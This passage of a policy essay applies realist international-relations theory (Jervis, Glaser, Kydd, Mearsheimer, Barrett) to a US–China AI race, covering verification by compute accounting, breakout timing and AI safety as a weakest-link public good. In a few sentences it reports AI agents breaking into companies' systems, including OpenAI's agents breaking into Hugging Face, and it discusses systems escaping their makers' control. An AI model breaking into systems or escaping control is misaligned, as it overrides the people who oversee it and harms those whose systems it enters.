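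Signing is also easy for a government that plans to cheat. In every row of the table, a country that races does better if its rival holds back, so it would sign a statement that encouraged its rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore count public promises as a weak form of commitment. Breaking one damages a government's reputation, but that matters little to a government that believes its survival is at stake.

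Who signs therefore matters a good deal. Reagan's signature in 1985 was informative partly because he had spent years building up American forces and could not easily be mistaken for someone who wanted an excuse to stop. Trump's would be informative for a similar reason. He has used the race with China to argue against regulation at home, and he would lose that argument if he declared the race unwinnable.

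A joint declaration that an AI race cannot be won would mean much less if a leader signed it without believing it. Reagan and Gorbachev did not need to persuade each other that hydrogen bombs destroy cities, because Hiroshima had already convinced them. A joint statement cannot convince a leader who puts q at 5% in the same way, and if he signed it anyway, his officials would know to ignore it.

One narrower statement is that no country would be safe from a superintelligence that its makers could not control. Governments could honestly sign this even if they disagreed about how likely a loss of control is. Signing it would leave both countries free to keep racing, much as the 1985 statement left both free to keep building missiles.

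## When do defensive realists expect rivals to cooperate, and does AI fit?

Even after a joint statement that nobody can win an AI race, both governments would still watch each other's laboratories. Their next moves would depend partly on how much each could lose by waiting and how much it could see of the other's work. Defensive realists study conditions like these. Like all realists, they assume that no authority stands above states to protect them, but they hold that states seek security more than power and can cooperate under some conditions. They can therefore ask when common security would work between governments that remain selfish and suspicious.

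### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis built his theory on whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and whether a state can tell from its rival's weapons which of the two the rival is preparing to do. The answers combine into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be safe |
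| Attack and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous world, a state that only wants to keep what it has must buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and its best protection is to strike first. Jervis's closest real case is Europe before the First World War. Officials thought attackers had a big advantage, so once war seemed likely, each army hurried to mobilise first.

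In the nuclear version, each side's missiles are vulnerable and aimed at the other's, and the danger is greater if each missile carries several warheads that can hit separate targets. Suppose each side has 100 missiles, and destroying one in its silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 50. With three warheads per missile, the attacker destroys all 100 with 67 missiles and keeps 33, so both sides would be tempted to fire first in a crisis.

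Jervis thinks most of history resembled the world in which defence has the advantage but is hard to distinguish from offence. Fortresses made invasion difficult, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also invade, so a state could not infer its neighbour's intentions from the kinds of weapons the neighbour bought. It could learn something from the number of weapons, because a country that only wanted to defend itself could manage with a smaller force than its likely opponent. But this evidence can mislead, because a frightened state may also buy more than it needs for defence.

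Jervis gives a hypothetical example of the world in which attack is easy but looks different from defence. Both sides keep their nuclear missiles on submarines, and submarines are easy to hunt. Missile submarines are poor weapons against each other, so building more of them doesn't threaten either side's ability to retaliate. Anti-submarine forces do threaten it, so a state that wants to reassure its rival can go without them. Jervis sees two difficulties. First, a navy has to study how to hunt submarines to know whether its own are safe, and it may need anti-submarine forces to protect merchant ships. Second, a government that knows it would never attack may wrongly assume that its rival won't mind these forces.

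If submarines are hard to hunt, the same forces produce the doubly stable world. Each side can build as many missiles as it likes without the other needing to respond. The designers of non-offensive defence wanted something similar on land.

Jervis argues that Europe would have been in this safest world in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their own weapons. Germany could have made itself secure with strong defences, and France could have made its frontier almost impregnable. The technology of 1914 favoured stability, but officials acted on the belief that it favoured attack. Any judgement about whether AI fits therefore has to consider both what the systems can do and what leaders believe about them.

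### Cooperation as self-help

In "Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help" (1994–95), the American political scientist Charles Glaser argued that a selfish state should prefer an agreement when the risks of arming are greater than the risk of being cheated. A state that arms may lose the arms race, or win it and face a rival that is more frightened and so more dangerous. Glaser was challenging the view of many realists that a state must compete because nobody will rescue it and it must rely on itself.

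Mearsheimer (2011) writes in *Realists as Idealists* that this article helped establish Glaser as a leading defensive realist. Glaser later expanded the argument into a book. George Washington University (2012) explains that, in Glaser's theory, a state choosing its strategy should consider its own motives and its material position. Power is only part of that position, and Glaser thinks it is a grave mistake to consider power alone. *Rational Theory of International Politics* adds what the state knows about its rival's motives, which can matter as much as weapons. American arguments about China often depend on beliefs about its motives. People who think China is largely content with the status quo tend to favour restraint, and people who think it wants to expand tend to favour competition.

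Glaser's argument seems to apply even more strongly to AI because a state that rushes could also lose control of its own AI, though extending the argument this way is an inference.

### Which concessions reassure?

Any government can say that it only wants to be safe. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled how a state might prove this with costly signals, which are concessions that involve a real sacrifice or risk. A concession reassures only if an aggressive state would be unlikely to make it. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

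Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that Washington wants only security. (The names could be swapped.) Washington then makes a concession that a government wanting only security would make 80% of the time. If an aggressive government would make it just as often, Beijing's estimate should stay at 40%. If an aggressive government would make it only 10% of the time, Beijing's estimate should rise to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.06), or about 84%.

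The concession must also be the right size. Suppose a rival's trust is worth 8 to a government that wants mutual restraint, and 3 to an aggressor that plans to exploit the rival once it lowers its guard. A concession that sacrifices 5 shows peaceful intent, because only the peaceful government would make it. A concession that sacrifices 2 doesn't, because both would make it. But if the rival's trust is worth 12 to the aggressor, no concession works, since the aggressor would make any concession that the peaceful government would.

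That last case is the worrying one for AI. If a short lead could be decisive, a government might accept almost any sacrifice to deceive a rival for a year, so even a sincere government could not prove its sincerity. Kydd's kind of reassurance therefore works only if the advantage from a lead is limited.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*. They found strong support for its predictions about the direction in which signals push players, but qualified support for its predictions about how often players cooperate. The model is probably a better guide to which concessions help than to how much cooperation they will produce.

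### Would AI favour the attacker?

People who want to race to AGI usually assume that controlling it first would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough for complete world domination. If AGI provides one, the attacker's advantage could hardly be greater. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could dominate the losers.

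James Fearon makes the most detailed case for doubting that AGI would undo mutual nuclear vulnerability, in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon argues that AGI would have to either destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once or stop every weapon the rival launched in retaliation.

A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, or move its missile submarines into large inland lakes, out of reach of the enemy's navy. Perfect missile defence would have similar problems, and a desperate state could still smuggle its bombs in, since, as Fearon remarks, governments that can't keep drugs out might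 not keep out small nuclear devices.

His example is North Korea. It has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made another country enormously rich, that country could not safely conquer a nuclear power.

Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender in conventional war too, because attackers have to cross open ground and AI would improve the aim of whoever is shooting at them. Hidden cyber intrusions could also make every government less sure that its own operations would work. He sees an important exception, in which a state that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its enemy's command systems might gain a great deal, at least for a while. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents make that exception harder to dismiss, although the agents got into companies' systems rather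 than an army's.

Fearon's argument about the invasion of a nuclear power is persuasive. It is less reassuring for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, and he accepts that better targeting could help China early in an attack on the island. He also assumes that AGI has limits, and admits that he has no answer to a system that could control people's minds, though he considers such a system fanciful.

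### What can rivals see?

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps applies Jervis's theory to AI and concludes that uncertainty is more dangerous than capability. Inspectors could count missiles, but progress in AI happens in datasets, private code and company data centres. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far the others have got. Fast development with moderate openness might therefore be safer than slow development with little openness. She also hopes that rivals could use AGI to simulate crises and so misread each other less.

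Miles Brundage takes the opposite view of speed, because companies in a hurry cut corners. He points out that they once held some models back for many months before release, but now often give outside testers only days or weeks.

Part of this disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027, computers would do nearly all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the murky period will be short anyway, and Kreps's reason for hurrying largely disappears.

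Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect AI breakthroughs to be fairly visible, because companies have commercial reasons to announce them. They worry more that armed forces can afterwards hide military projects behind civilian ones. An AI-steered cargo ship needs no crew quarters, so a navy could add missile launchers to one and it would still look like a merchant vessel.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI systems look alike, and both are so widespread that an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose other secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power station revealed little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

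Vaynman and Volpe do not think military and civilian AI will always be hard to tell apart. In the 1960s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets used similar launch arrangements. By the 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets remained above ground and used liquid fuel. Governments had made these choices for their own reasons, but rivals could see the difference. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form a cartel that creates such differences on purpose, for example by requiring digital watermarks or special hardware in military AI.

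Jervis asked whether a rival could tell attack from defence. The proposed watermark would identify a system as military, but it would not show whether the system was for attack or defence. A state that wanted to hide a military system could also leave the watermark off.

### How long does a lead take to matter?

Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could ignore minor upheavals and wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and might be too late if it waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs. Britain rejected that claim. A government that falls behind in AI can wait, as Britain did, if its rivals need years to turn their lead into power, but it has to act before their intentions are clear if they need only weeks.

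Most contributors to the 2025 collection expect countries to be slow to turn AI advances into power. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained units and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, assumes that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Vaynman and Volpe expect the gaps between the leading countries to be too short and uncertain for anyone to exploit.

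Brundage writes that the competitive balance already shifts within weeks or months, but he is talking about companies' products, so he and the others could all be right. A laboratory can take the lead in a month, but an army needs years to change its equipment and training. Cyber weapons are the most likely exception, because nobody has to build a factory before using them.

### Which world does AI resemble?

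None of these authors assigns AI to one of Jervis's four worlds, so the last column below is an inference from what they wrote.

| Author | Who has the advantage? | Can rivals tell what they face? | Nearest world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | A state that fears losing its deterrent may feel it must strike first | Only with audits and records of computing power | Doubly dangerous, unless verification improves |
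| Kreps | No clear verdict | Poorly, until AGI arrives in the open | Attack and defence look alike for now |
| Vaynman and Volpe | No clear verdict, but leads are short | No, unless governments make military AI distinct | Attack and defence look alike, but policy could change this |
| Mueller | Depends on what leaders believe | Outsiders will struggle to track progress | Defence ahead in fact, perhaps not in leaders' minds |
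| Fearon | The defender, at least between nuclear powers | Monitoring is very difficult | Defence ahead, but hard to tell from attack |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, with his fear of a decisive lead, belongs near Brundage in this table.

For the United States and China, Fearon's position seems the most plausible. Both have nuclear weapons that AI is unlikely to neutralise soon, and neither can see much of what the other is doing. According to Jervis, rivals in that position can often both be safe if they are roughly equal in power and do not demand too much security. The danger is that leaders will act as though the attacker will win, as they did in 1914. President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins everything is a belief of that kind, and Mueller warns that such a belief can lead to war even if it is false.

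Jervis's worlds cover only what a rival might do with its weapons, so they leave out one of the main dangers of AI, that a system might escape its makers' control.

### What would make AI safer for rivals?

Governments could slow the conversion of an AI lead into power by separating nuclear command systems more strictly from other networks and keeping some codes on paper, as Fearon suggests. Mueller also suggests building spare capacity into AI infrastructure and improving the ability to trace cyberattacks. Few of these measures would threaten the other side. They would also make a secret lead less valuable, which would make Kydd's concessions more believable.

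Easier verification would also help. Brundage proposes accounting for computing power. Each chip can perform a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors who know where the advanced chips are, and what most of them are doing, can work out how much computing power is unexplained, which he calls "dark compute".

Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. A secret training run that needs ten million chip-days would take 200 days on the other 50,000. If the inspectors could account for 99%, it would take 1,000 days. They would only have to slow cheating enough for others to respond, not prevent it entirely. Better training methods would shorten these times, so the inspectors would have to keep improving.

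Opening data centres to this kind of accounting would also pass Kydd's test better than most gestures, because a government planning a secret sprint would have to abandon its plan. But an honest government would lose trade and military secrets. Cheaper and less intrusive methods would reduce that loss while still forcing a cheat to give up its sprint.

Mueller considers a stranger form of reassurance, in which the United States would deliberately leave its AI facilities open to attack. China might then worry less about American plans, since it could respond to them by striking the facilities. But the scheme would prevent the United States from hardening its data centres, and it would work only if China believed it could do enough damage.

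### Should AI be a security contest at all?

The discussion so far treats AI as a contest over national security. Scholars of securitisation, the process by which political actors turn a problem into a security threat, would question that assumption. How much of a technology governments should treat as a threat depends on more than the technology itself. If Washington regards every advance in AI as a military gain, Beijing could easily mistake the resulting secrecy and haste for preparation to attack, and respond in kind.

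For a related reason, Vaynman and Volpe object to treating AI as a stand-alone "superweapon". They compare it to electricity, which improved many weapons but is not itself a weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a government can influence whether its opponent races, so Washington should not base its decisions on the assumption that China will race.

The way leaders talk matters here. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead to avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he concedes that the US government has a small voice compared with companies that exaggerate to attract investment. Jervis gave similar advice about nuclear superiority, which works best as a bargaining tool when both sides believe in it. The United States could therefore have weakened any Soviet claim to superiority by calling the idea nonsense.

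This criticism can go too far. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to an army whatever officials call it, and generals in both countries will notice. Keeping the list of security matters short would be more practical. Washington could restrict hacking tools, systems that help design pathogens, and anything connected to nuclear command, and still let a Chinese hospital buy an American program for reading X-rays.

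## Why do other realists think a shared danger is not enough?

Offensive realists are more pessimistic than Jervis or Glaser. They hold that uncertainty about others' intentions drives great powers to seek as much power as they can. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, bases the theory on five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some means of attacking others, no state can be certain what the others intend, all states want to survive, and all think strategically about how to do so. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, and Mearsheimer stresses that survival is a defensive aim. But he argues that together the assumptions push even a peaceful government to seek an advantage over its rivals, because nobody will rescue it if it misjudges them.

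On this view, two governments could both believe that AI might kill everyone and still find it too risky to stop.

### Intentions can change

Mearsheimer writes that even if a state is entirely peaceful, others can't be sure of it, and its intentions may turn from benign to malign from one day to the next. He gives the example of German reunification, when Britain and France immediately began to think about the dangers of a united Germany, even though they had been close allies of West Germany for almost 45 years. If allies worry like this, Washington and Beijing can hardly expect to trust each other.

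Other realists argue that the usual ways of gaining trust are unreliable. According to *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it wants. *Intentions in Great Power Politics* makes the same case about famous examples of supposed trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906. Kydd's costly signals are open to the same doubt, because a large concession may show what today's leader wants but says little about the next one. An AI agreement would probably have to outlast several American presidents.

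The German example is weaker than it looks, because Britain and France worried about Germany but did not start an arms race with it. Governments act on how likely a danger seems and what it would cost to guard against, and they don't require certainty in other decisions. Slenzok's *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* makes a related criticism from economics, that the theory implicitly treats national survival as an absolute goal. Yet no country spends its whole income on defence, although doing so would presumably make it a little harder to conquer.

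AI adds a difficulty that Mearsheimer had no reason to consider in 1994. "Prepare for the worst" is clear advice when the worst outcome is an attack by a rival. But a state that puts survival first and also fears losing control of its own AI systems would have to weigh that risk against the risk of attack, which could favour restraint.

Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can strike deals that roughly match the distribution of power and satisfy their concerns about cheating. He counts the superpowers' arms control agreements among them. Most of the argument about AI is over how often deals could meet those two conditions.

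### Who gains more?

Mearsheimer thinks concern for security forces states to consider relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with their rivals, because a rival can turn its extra gains into military power. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would leave it better off if its rival would gain more, whereas a state that looked only at absolute gains would accept it.

Joseph Grieco, whose work Mearsheimer draws on, put this into a formula. If a deal gives a state *v* and its rival *w*, the state values the deal at

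v − k(w − v)

where *k* is how much it minds a gap. Suppose that an exchange of safety research is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. With *k* at 1, Washington values the exchange at 4 − 2 = 2 and accepts. With *k* at 3, it gets 4 − 6 = −2 and refuses, although it would have been better off.

The two countries could close the gap by changing the terms. If China also gives the United States something worth 1 to each of them, both end up with 5 and *k* no longer matters. This works for goods with a known value, but nobody can know in advance what a safety method is worth, particularly if it might also make models more capable.

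Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two rivals. But he found that they matter much less if the rivals were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma to begin with, or if more than two states are involved. The invented AI race described earlier supports him only if governments put a low enough weight, *k*, on relative gains. In the version where one country racing creates a 20% risk of catastrophe, each country gets 6 if both hold back. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with −6, a gap of 8, so racing alone is worth 2 + 8*k*. Once *k* exceeds 0.5, this is more than 6, and the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

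If the risk rises to 50%, racing alone gives −10 and leaves the rival with −15. The gap is only 5, so *k* has to exceed 3.2 before racing looks better than mutual restraint. A catastrophe leaves neither side ahead, so the more likely it is, the smaller the advantage a government can expect from racing alone. Shared danger therefore weakens the relative-gains objection, but only for governments that already think the danger is large.

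Robert Powell replied that a state's concern for relative gains depends mainly on whether its rival could gain by using force. If war would ruin both sides, a gap in wealth or technology is less frightening. That should make it easier for the United States and China to cooperate, since both have nuclear weapons, unless their leaders expect AI to make those weapons useless.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that neither the United States nor China wants humanity to die out, but that their interests conflict over the outcomes between extinction and the best case, where the question is who ends up with more power. They think Washington has less to lose from cooperation than it supposes, because export controls can only delay very capable Chinese AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic. VOA reports his view that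 China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Both views could be right, because a temporary lead is worth less to the country that holds it but still gives the other country a reason to keep competing.

### Cheating and the clock

Military agreements carry what Mearsheimer, borrowing from the political scientist Charles Lipson, calls a "special peril of defection". Weapons can shift the balance of power quickly, so a country that cheats may win before its victim has recovered. If a country breaks a fishing quota, by contrast, its neighbours lose some fish and can retaliate next season.

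An agreement is reasonably safe from this kind of breakout if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time until cheating pays off

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training models above a certain size, and either would need 12 months of secret work to gain an advantage the other could not undo. One of them cheats, and inspectors notice missing computing power after 5 months. The two governments argue about the evidence for 2 more months, and the country that complied then needs 4 months to restart its own programme. That takes 11 months in total, one month less than the cheating country needs.

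| Invented case | Detect | Decide | Respond | Total | Cheating pays off after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 months | 12 months | Safe by 1 month |
| Training methods improve | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 months | 8 months | Too late by 3 months |
| Monthly chip counts, teams on standby | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 months | 8 months | Safe by 2 months |

Ordinary research moves the agreement from the first row to the second even if nobody breaks a rule, so inspectors would have to get faster every year to keep up. The third row also has a drawback. A country that keeps its researchers ready to restart within two months as insurance against cheating can also restart for its own purposes, so its rival sees what looks like preparation to cheat.

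These figures assume that the two countries start level. If the cheating country starts six months behind, it has to catch up first, which gives inspectors about six more months to detect the cheating, while a six-month lead gives them about six fewer. The country that is behind therefore has more to fear from secret work and should want stricter inspections.

Governments can be very slow to decide how to respond to cheating. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. Detection can take even longer, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Moscow admitted only after two decades. Neither violation allowed Moscow to defeat anyone, because the advantage from those weapons was small or slow to arrive. Late detection can lead to defeat only if cheating brings a large advantage quickly. Someone who thinks an AI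 lead would take years to matter can therefore tolerate fairly poor inspection, but no inspection system yet proposed would be likely to satisfy someone who expects a decisive lead within months.

### What happened to the treaties

Mearsheimer points out that the European powers cooperated a great deal in the forty years before 1914 and still went to war. The arms control agreements of the past forty years have not worked much better.

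| Treaty | Signed | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1987 | Banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles based on land | The United States left in 2019 |
| CFE | 1990 | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment in Europe | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

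New START, which allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, broke down gradually. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), the pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them again two years later, leaving both governments to rely largely on their own intelligence. McNamara attributes the loss of such treaties to the wider breakdown in relations. The Palme Commission had warned against linking arms control to other disputes in this way.

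Moscow offered to keep the limits for a while after the treaty expired. Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, and six months later the two governments were not discussing a successor, as Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the situation "extremely dangerous", according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. He also said that future talks would have to take account of British and French weapons.

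On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for it and did not mention treaty negotiations. China still refuses to join three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. Mearsheimer's theory explains this well. An agreement between Washington and Moscow reflected the distribution of power when they were the only major nuclear powers, and it appeals less to Washington as China's arsenal grows.

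In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), Keohane and Martin defend institutions against Mearsheimer's claim that they matter little. They argue that if he were right, governments would have no good reason to put so much work into institutions. Mearsheimer attributed this work to the ideology of American policymakers, an explanation that Keohane and Martin find hard to accept.

Arms control treaties have also achieved more than a list of the ones that ended suggests. The INF Treaty lasted more than thirty years, and its parties destroyed the missiles it covered. McNamara observes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has outlived many of the bilateral agreements. An AI agreement might be worth having even if it lasted only ten years, as long as researchers learned how to control powerful systems in that time.

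A pause in AI training would be easier to reverse than the INF Treaty, though. Russia could not rebuild its intermediate-range missile force on the day the treaty ended. If a pause ended in the same way, developers would still have their chips and researchers would still have their knowledge.

### Is the talk of danger sincere?

An appeal to shared danger may be a tactic. A country that is behind has a motive to tell the leading country that the technology is too dangerous to pursue at full speed, and the leading country has a motive to call for rules that preserve its lead.

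Which country a proposal favours depends on its details. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If both stop for a year, the leader keeps its six-month lead. If they agree on a ceiling that only the leader has reached, its rival can catch up in six months. People who are sincerely frightened could make either proposal, and each would look like a trick to the government it disadvantages.

American officials say they are wary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, preparing for the Shenzhen meeting, said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Even Brundage and Werner, who want a deal, warn against "naively trusting Chinese overtures on safety".

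Beijing has its own reasons to distrust Washington. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen declaration, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. After the summit, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Washington wants safety for itself and slower progress for China. Brundage and Werner think Chinese leaders might even see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, and could then cut corners on safety or go to war. They advise Washington to make clear that it does not aim to threaten the Party's rule.

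Insincerity is a smaller obstacle than it seems if the terms can be checked. Many people suspected that Reagan offered the zero option on missiles because he expected Moscow to refuse it, but Moscow eventually accepted and both sides destroyed the missiles. A government that suspects a trick can respond by proposing terms that would constrain a cheat as much as an honest party. Brundage and Werner expect that checking such terms would probably require tracking the use of computing power. The suspicion is more justified when one side asks the other to slow down first or while they talk.

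### Did one side always give up more?

The historical record supports a further objection, that common security worked only when one government was willing to concede more than the other. The Soviet Union destroyed far more missiles under the INF Treaty than the United States did, and it withdrew its tank divisions from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems ready to make such unequal concessions.

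This objection is mostly true of the 1980s, and supporters of common security have a weaker answer to it than to any other. They can say that reaching equal limits required unequal cuts, since the Soviet Union started with more. They can also point to Kennedy and Khrushchev's exchange of 1963 and the nuclear withdrawals of 1991, in which both sides gave up something comparable. But neither exchange required much sacrifice. There is no clear case in which two rivals who both hoped to win gave up equal amounts of something they both badly wanted.

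An AI agreement would probably have to be that case, or else begin with things that neither side values much.

### Does deterrence do any better?

Uncertainty about intentions weakens deterrence less than it weakens common security, because a threat of retaliation is meant to restrain both hostile and frightened rivals. But Mearsheimer himself writes that potential aggressors are often difficult to deter. The rival also can't be sure of the intentions of the state making the threat. If the United States prepared to sabotage Chinese data centres but intended to do so only in an emergency, China could not be sure that it would wait for one.

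Relative gains would be at least as much of a problem under a regime like MAIM. Mutual sabotage sets back the country with the better project more, so the leader would have to accept that its rival could take away its advantage at any time. The timing problem is also much the same. A government must still find a secret project and disable it before it succeeds, just as under an agreement it would have to find the project and restart its own programme in time. In one respect the threat of sabotage is harder to use than an agreement. Kreps and colleagues note that a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might stay hidden, and a state can't punish an attacker it has not identified.

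Deterrence has an advantage when relations worsen, because it doesn't require a signed agreement, inspectors or renewal. The United States and Russia kept deterring each other with nuclear weapons after New START expired. They now do so without agreed limits or inspections, and each has to plan for what the other might be building.

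## Is AI safety a global public good?

Offensive realists and their critics argue about two governments that fear each other. Many scientists and some diplomats instead describe AI safety as a global public good, meaning a benefit that no country can be denied and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the others. On this view, the problem is mostly deciding who does the work and who pays. Governments have sometimes solved such problems, even with rivals.

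In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett uses star-gazing to explain public goods. Someone who watches a meteor shower leaves just as much of it for everyone else, and if one household turns off a floodlight, the whole street sees better. Each household therefore has a reason to wait for its neighbours to act. A national government can overcome this free-riding with taxes and laws, but no world government exists to tax countries, so countries have to supply global public goods voluntarily.

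*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that cooperation is "the most rational choice" because no country can meet global challenges alone. But each country can still do best by free-riding, just as each player in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma does best by defecting.

A lower risk of losing control of AI fits the definition of a global public good. If an engineer in Shanghai prevents a global catastrophe, people in Ohio survive too, whether or not they helped to pay her. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) distinguishes this benefit from the tools that produce it. The tools are less public. A chip running safety tests can't train a model at the same time, and a company can keep its methods secret.

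### Best effort, total effort, weakest effort

Barrett sorts public goods by how countries' contributions combine. Some depend on the single best effort. Americans funded by a private charity developed the polio vaccines for their own use, and other countries could then use them too. Similarly, if one laboratory published a reliable way to control a powerful model, nobody else would have to discover it.

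If such a discovery is worth more to the country that gains most from it than it costs, Barrett expects that somebody will probably supply it, perhaps that country alone. If it costs more than that but less than the combined benefit to all countries, they have to share the cost, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a joint project of this kind for AI safety, partly because the research may be underfunded by default. But avoiding a catastrophe would surely be worth more to the United States alone than any plausible research budget. Cost is probably a smaller obstacle than uncertainty about which research will work.

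Other goods depend on total effort. Cuts in greenhouse gases are an example, because a tonne saved counts the same in any country. Shared monitoring is partly like this, because each incident report adds to what everyone knows. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, suggests a joint American and Chinese committee to keep an up-to-date list of warning signs in AI models. He also wants the two governments to track dangerous AI agents released by third parties. Barrett warns that with such goods, one country may do less when another does more. A government that can read its rival's incident reports may see less need to collect its own.

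Reports from open laboratories, however many there are, also reveal little about a secret one. Blomquist and colleagues therefore want basic monitoring everywhere that people develop or deploy AI, and count it among the goods that depend on the weakest effort. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* repeats the economist Jack Hirshleifer's standard example of an island surrounded by dykes, where the lowest dyke determines how well the whole island is protected from floods.

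Preventing a loss of control belongs mainly in this last group. One escaped system could harm everyone, however careful the other developers had been. Even publishing a perfect method for preventing escapes would not remove that risk until the least careful developer used it.

### The least careful developer

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If one developer's chance is 10% instead, the overall chance rises to 1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.90), or about 17%.

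| Yearly risk of each developer | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Five at 2% | 9.6% |
| Four at 2%, one at 10% | 17.0% |
| Four at 1%, one at 10% | 13.5% |
| Four at zero, one at 10% | 10.0% |
| Four at 4%, one at 10% | 23.6% |

If the four careful developers halved their own risks, the total risk would fall by 3 to 4 percentage points. Bringing the fifth developer's risk down to their level instead would cut the total by more than 7 points. Unlike on Hirshleifer's island, every developer's effort makes some difference, but the total can never be lower than the risk from the worst developer.

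The arithmetic assumes that the five developers fail independently, and they probably would not. If they all relied on the same flawed safety method, they might fail together, which would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe. In the extreme case, where all five fail in the same circumstances, the total in the first row is 2% instead of 9.6%. But no developer would then have a sound system to help contain the others' mistakes.

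Developers also affect one another's risks. A reckless competitor may push the others to hurry, which doubles their risks in the last row of the table. One failure can also cause another. For example, an agent could break into a rival developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and damage its safeguards. These effects could push the total risk above the figure that assumes independence.

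If safety depends most on the least careful developer, more careful developers have a selfish reason to help that one. Countries had a similar reason to help each other eradicate smallpox, since a single infected country could have undone everyone's work. According to Barrett, eradication cost about $100 million more than merely controlling the disease and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still nearly failed. Poor countries paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating smallpox within their borders and received little voluntary aid from abroad. Governments were slow to pay despite the high return, even though none of them had to worry that a vaccinated neighbour would become a stronger rival. An American laboratory that gave its best safety methods to a Chinese one would have to worry about that, at least for methods that also improve the model.

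### What the declarations ask for

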